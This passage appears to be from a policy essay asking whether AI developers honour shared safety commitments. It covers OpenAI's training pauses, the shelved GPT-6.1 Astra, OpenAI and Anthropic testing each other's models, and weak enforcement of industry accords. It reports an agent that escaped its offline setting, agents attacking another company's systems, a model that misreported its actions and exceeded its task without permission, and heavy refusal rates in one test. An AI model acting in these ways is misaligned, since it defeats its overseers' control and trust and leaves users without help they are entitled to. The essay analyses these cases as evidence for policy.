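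OpenAI's next pause came after 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then stopped training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

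These pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay that its rivals have not agreed to share. They are weaker evidence that shared promises bind developers. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems, and the company risked lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers if it happened again, so it would have had good reasons to stop even if it had never signed anything. It also stopped only after its agents had done harm, whereas a release commitment is supposed to take effect before any harm occurs.

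### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This is the decision that most resembles a kept release commitment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model had deceived users more than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it went beyond its assigned task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

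Jain said that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, but that a more persistent model was also more likely to carry on without permission. In this case the tests changed the decision, as they are meant to under a safety framework.

But customers would have noticed these faults. A company that uses an AI agent to edit its software does not want one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up an improvement rather than its whole place in the market. The case is therefore closer to the chemical industry's safety codes, which companies had their own reasons to follow, than to its pollution code. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that posed a danger mainly to other people.

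OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. The public learned from OpenAI that the model had failed, and would probably not have found out if OpenAI had lowered the standard slightly and launched on time.

In April, Anthropic released its Mythos model to only a few trusted organisations. According to NDTV, the US government barred the company on 12 June from releasing the model to foreigners, citing national security, and lifted the ban on 30 June. The ban was compulsory, so Anthropic could not avoid it by rewriting its policy or leaving an association.

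### Rivals testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2025 that direct competitors can examine each other's products. That summer, each ran its own safety tests on the other's models with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The results did not all favour the company that ran the tests. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but it judged o3 at least as well behaved as its own models in many respects. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy and so made few mistakes, while OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

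All these models were already on sale, so neither company had to show a rival an unreleased product, but a bad result could not delay a launch either. Either company could have declined to take part or to publish. The exercise is good evidence that rivals can test each other's models competently, but it gives little indication of whether they would accept a rival's verdict on a model they were about to release.

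### Sanctions by a shared body

Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor any other body that developers share is reported to have sanctioned a developer in the cases above. Google, a founding member of the Forum, faced criticism over Gemini 2.5 Pro from journalists, campaigners and members of parliament, and Anthropic faced criticism from researchers and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. The Forum may have raised either matter in private, but doing so would have had little consequence for the company involved.

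The existing texts give shared bodies almost nothing to enforce, so this record can't show that such a body would fail to discipline a developer if it tried. Nobody has yet seen a developer choose between accepting a penalty from its peers and leaving, as Novo Nordisk and Northern & Shell had to do in their industries.

The White House accord has not changed this so far. When the Associated Press asked in October how the government would monitor the six signatories, the White House did not answer directly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry*. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators. Nvidia and SpaceXAI did not reply. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard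 law" and pointed out that developers now produce a new generation of models within weeks.
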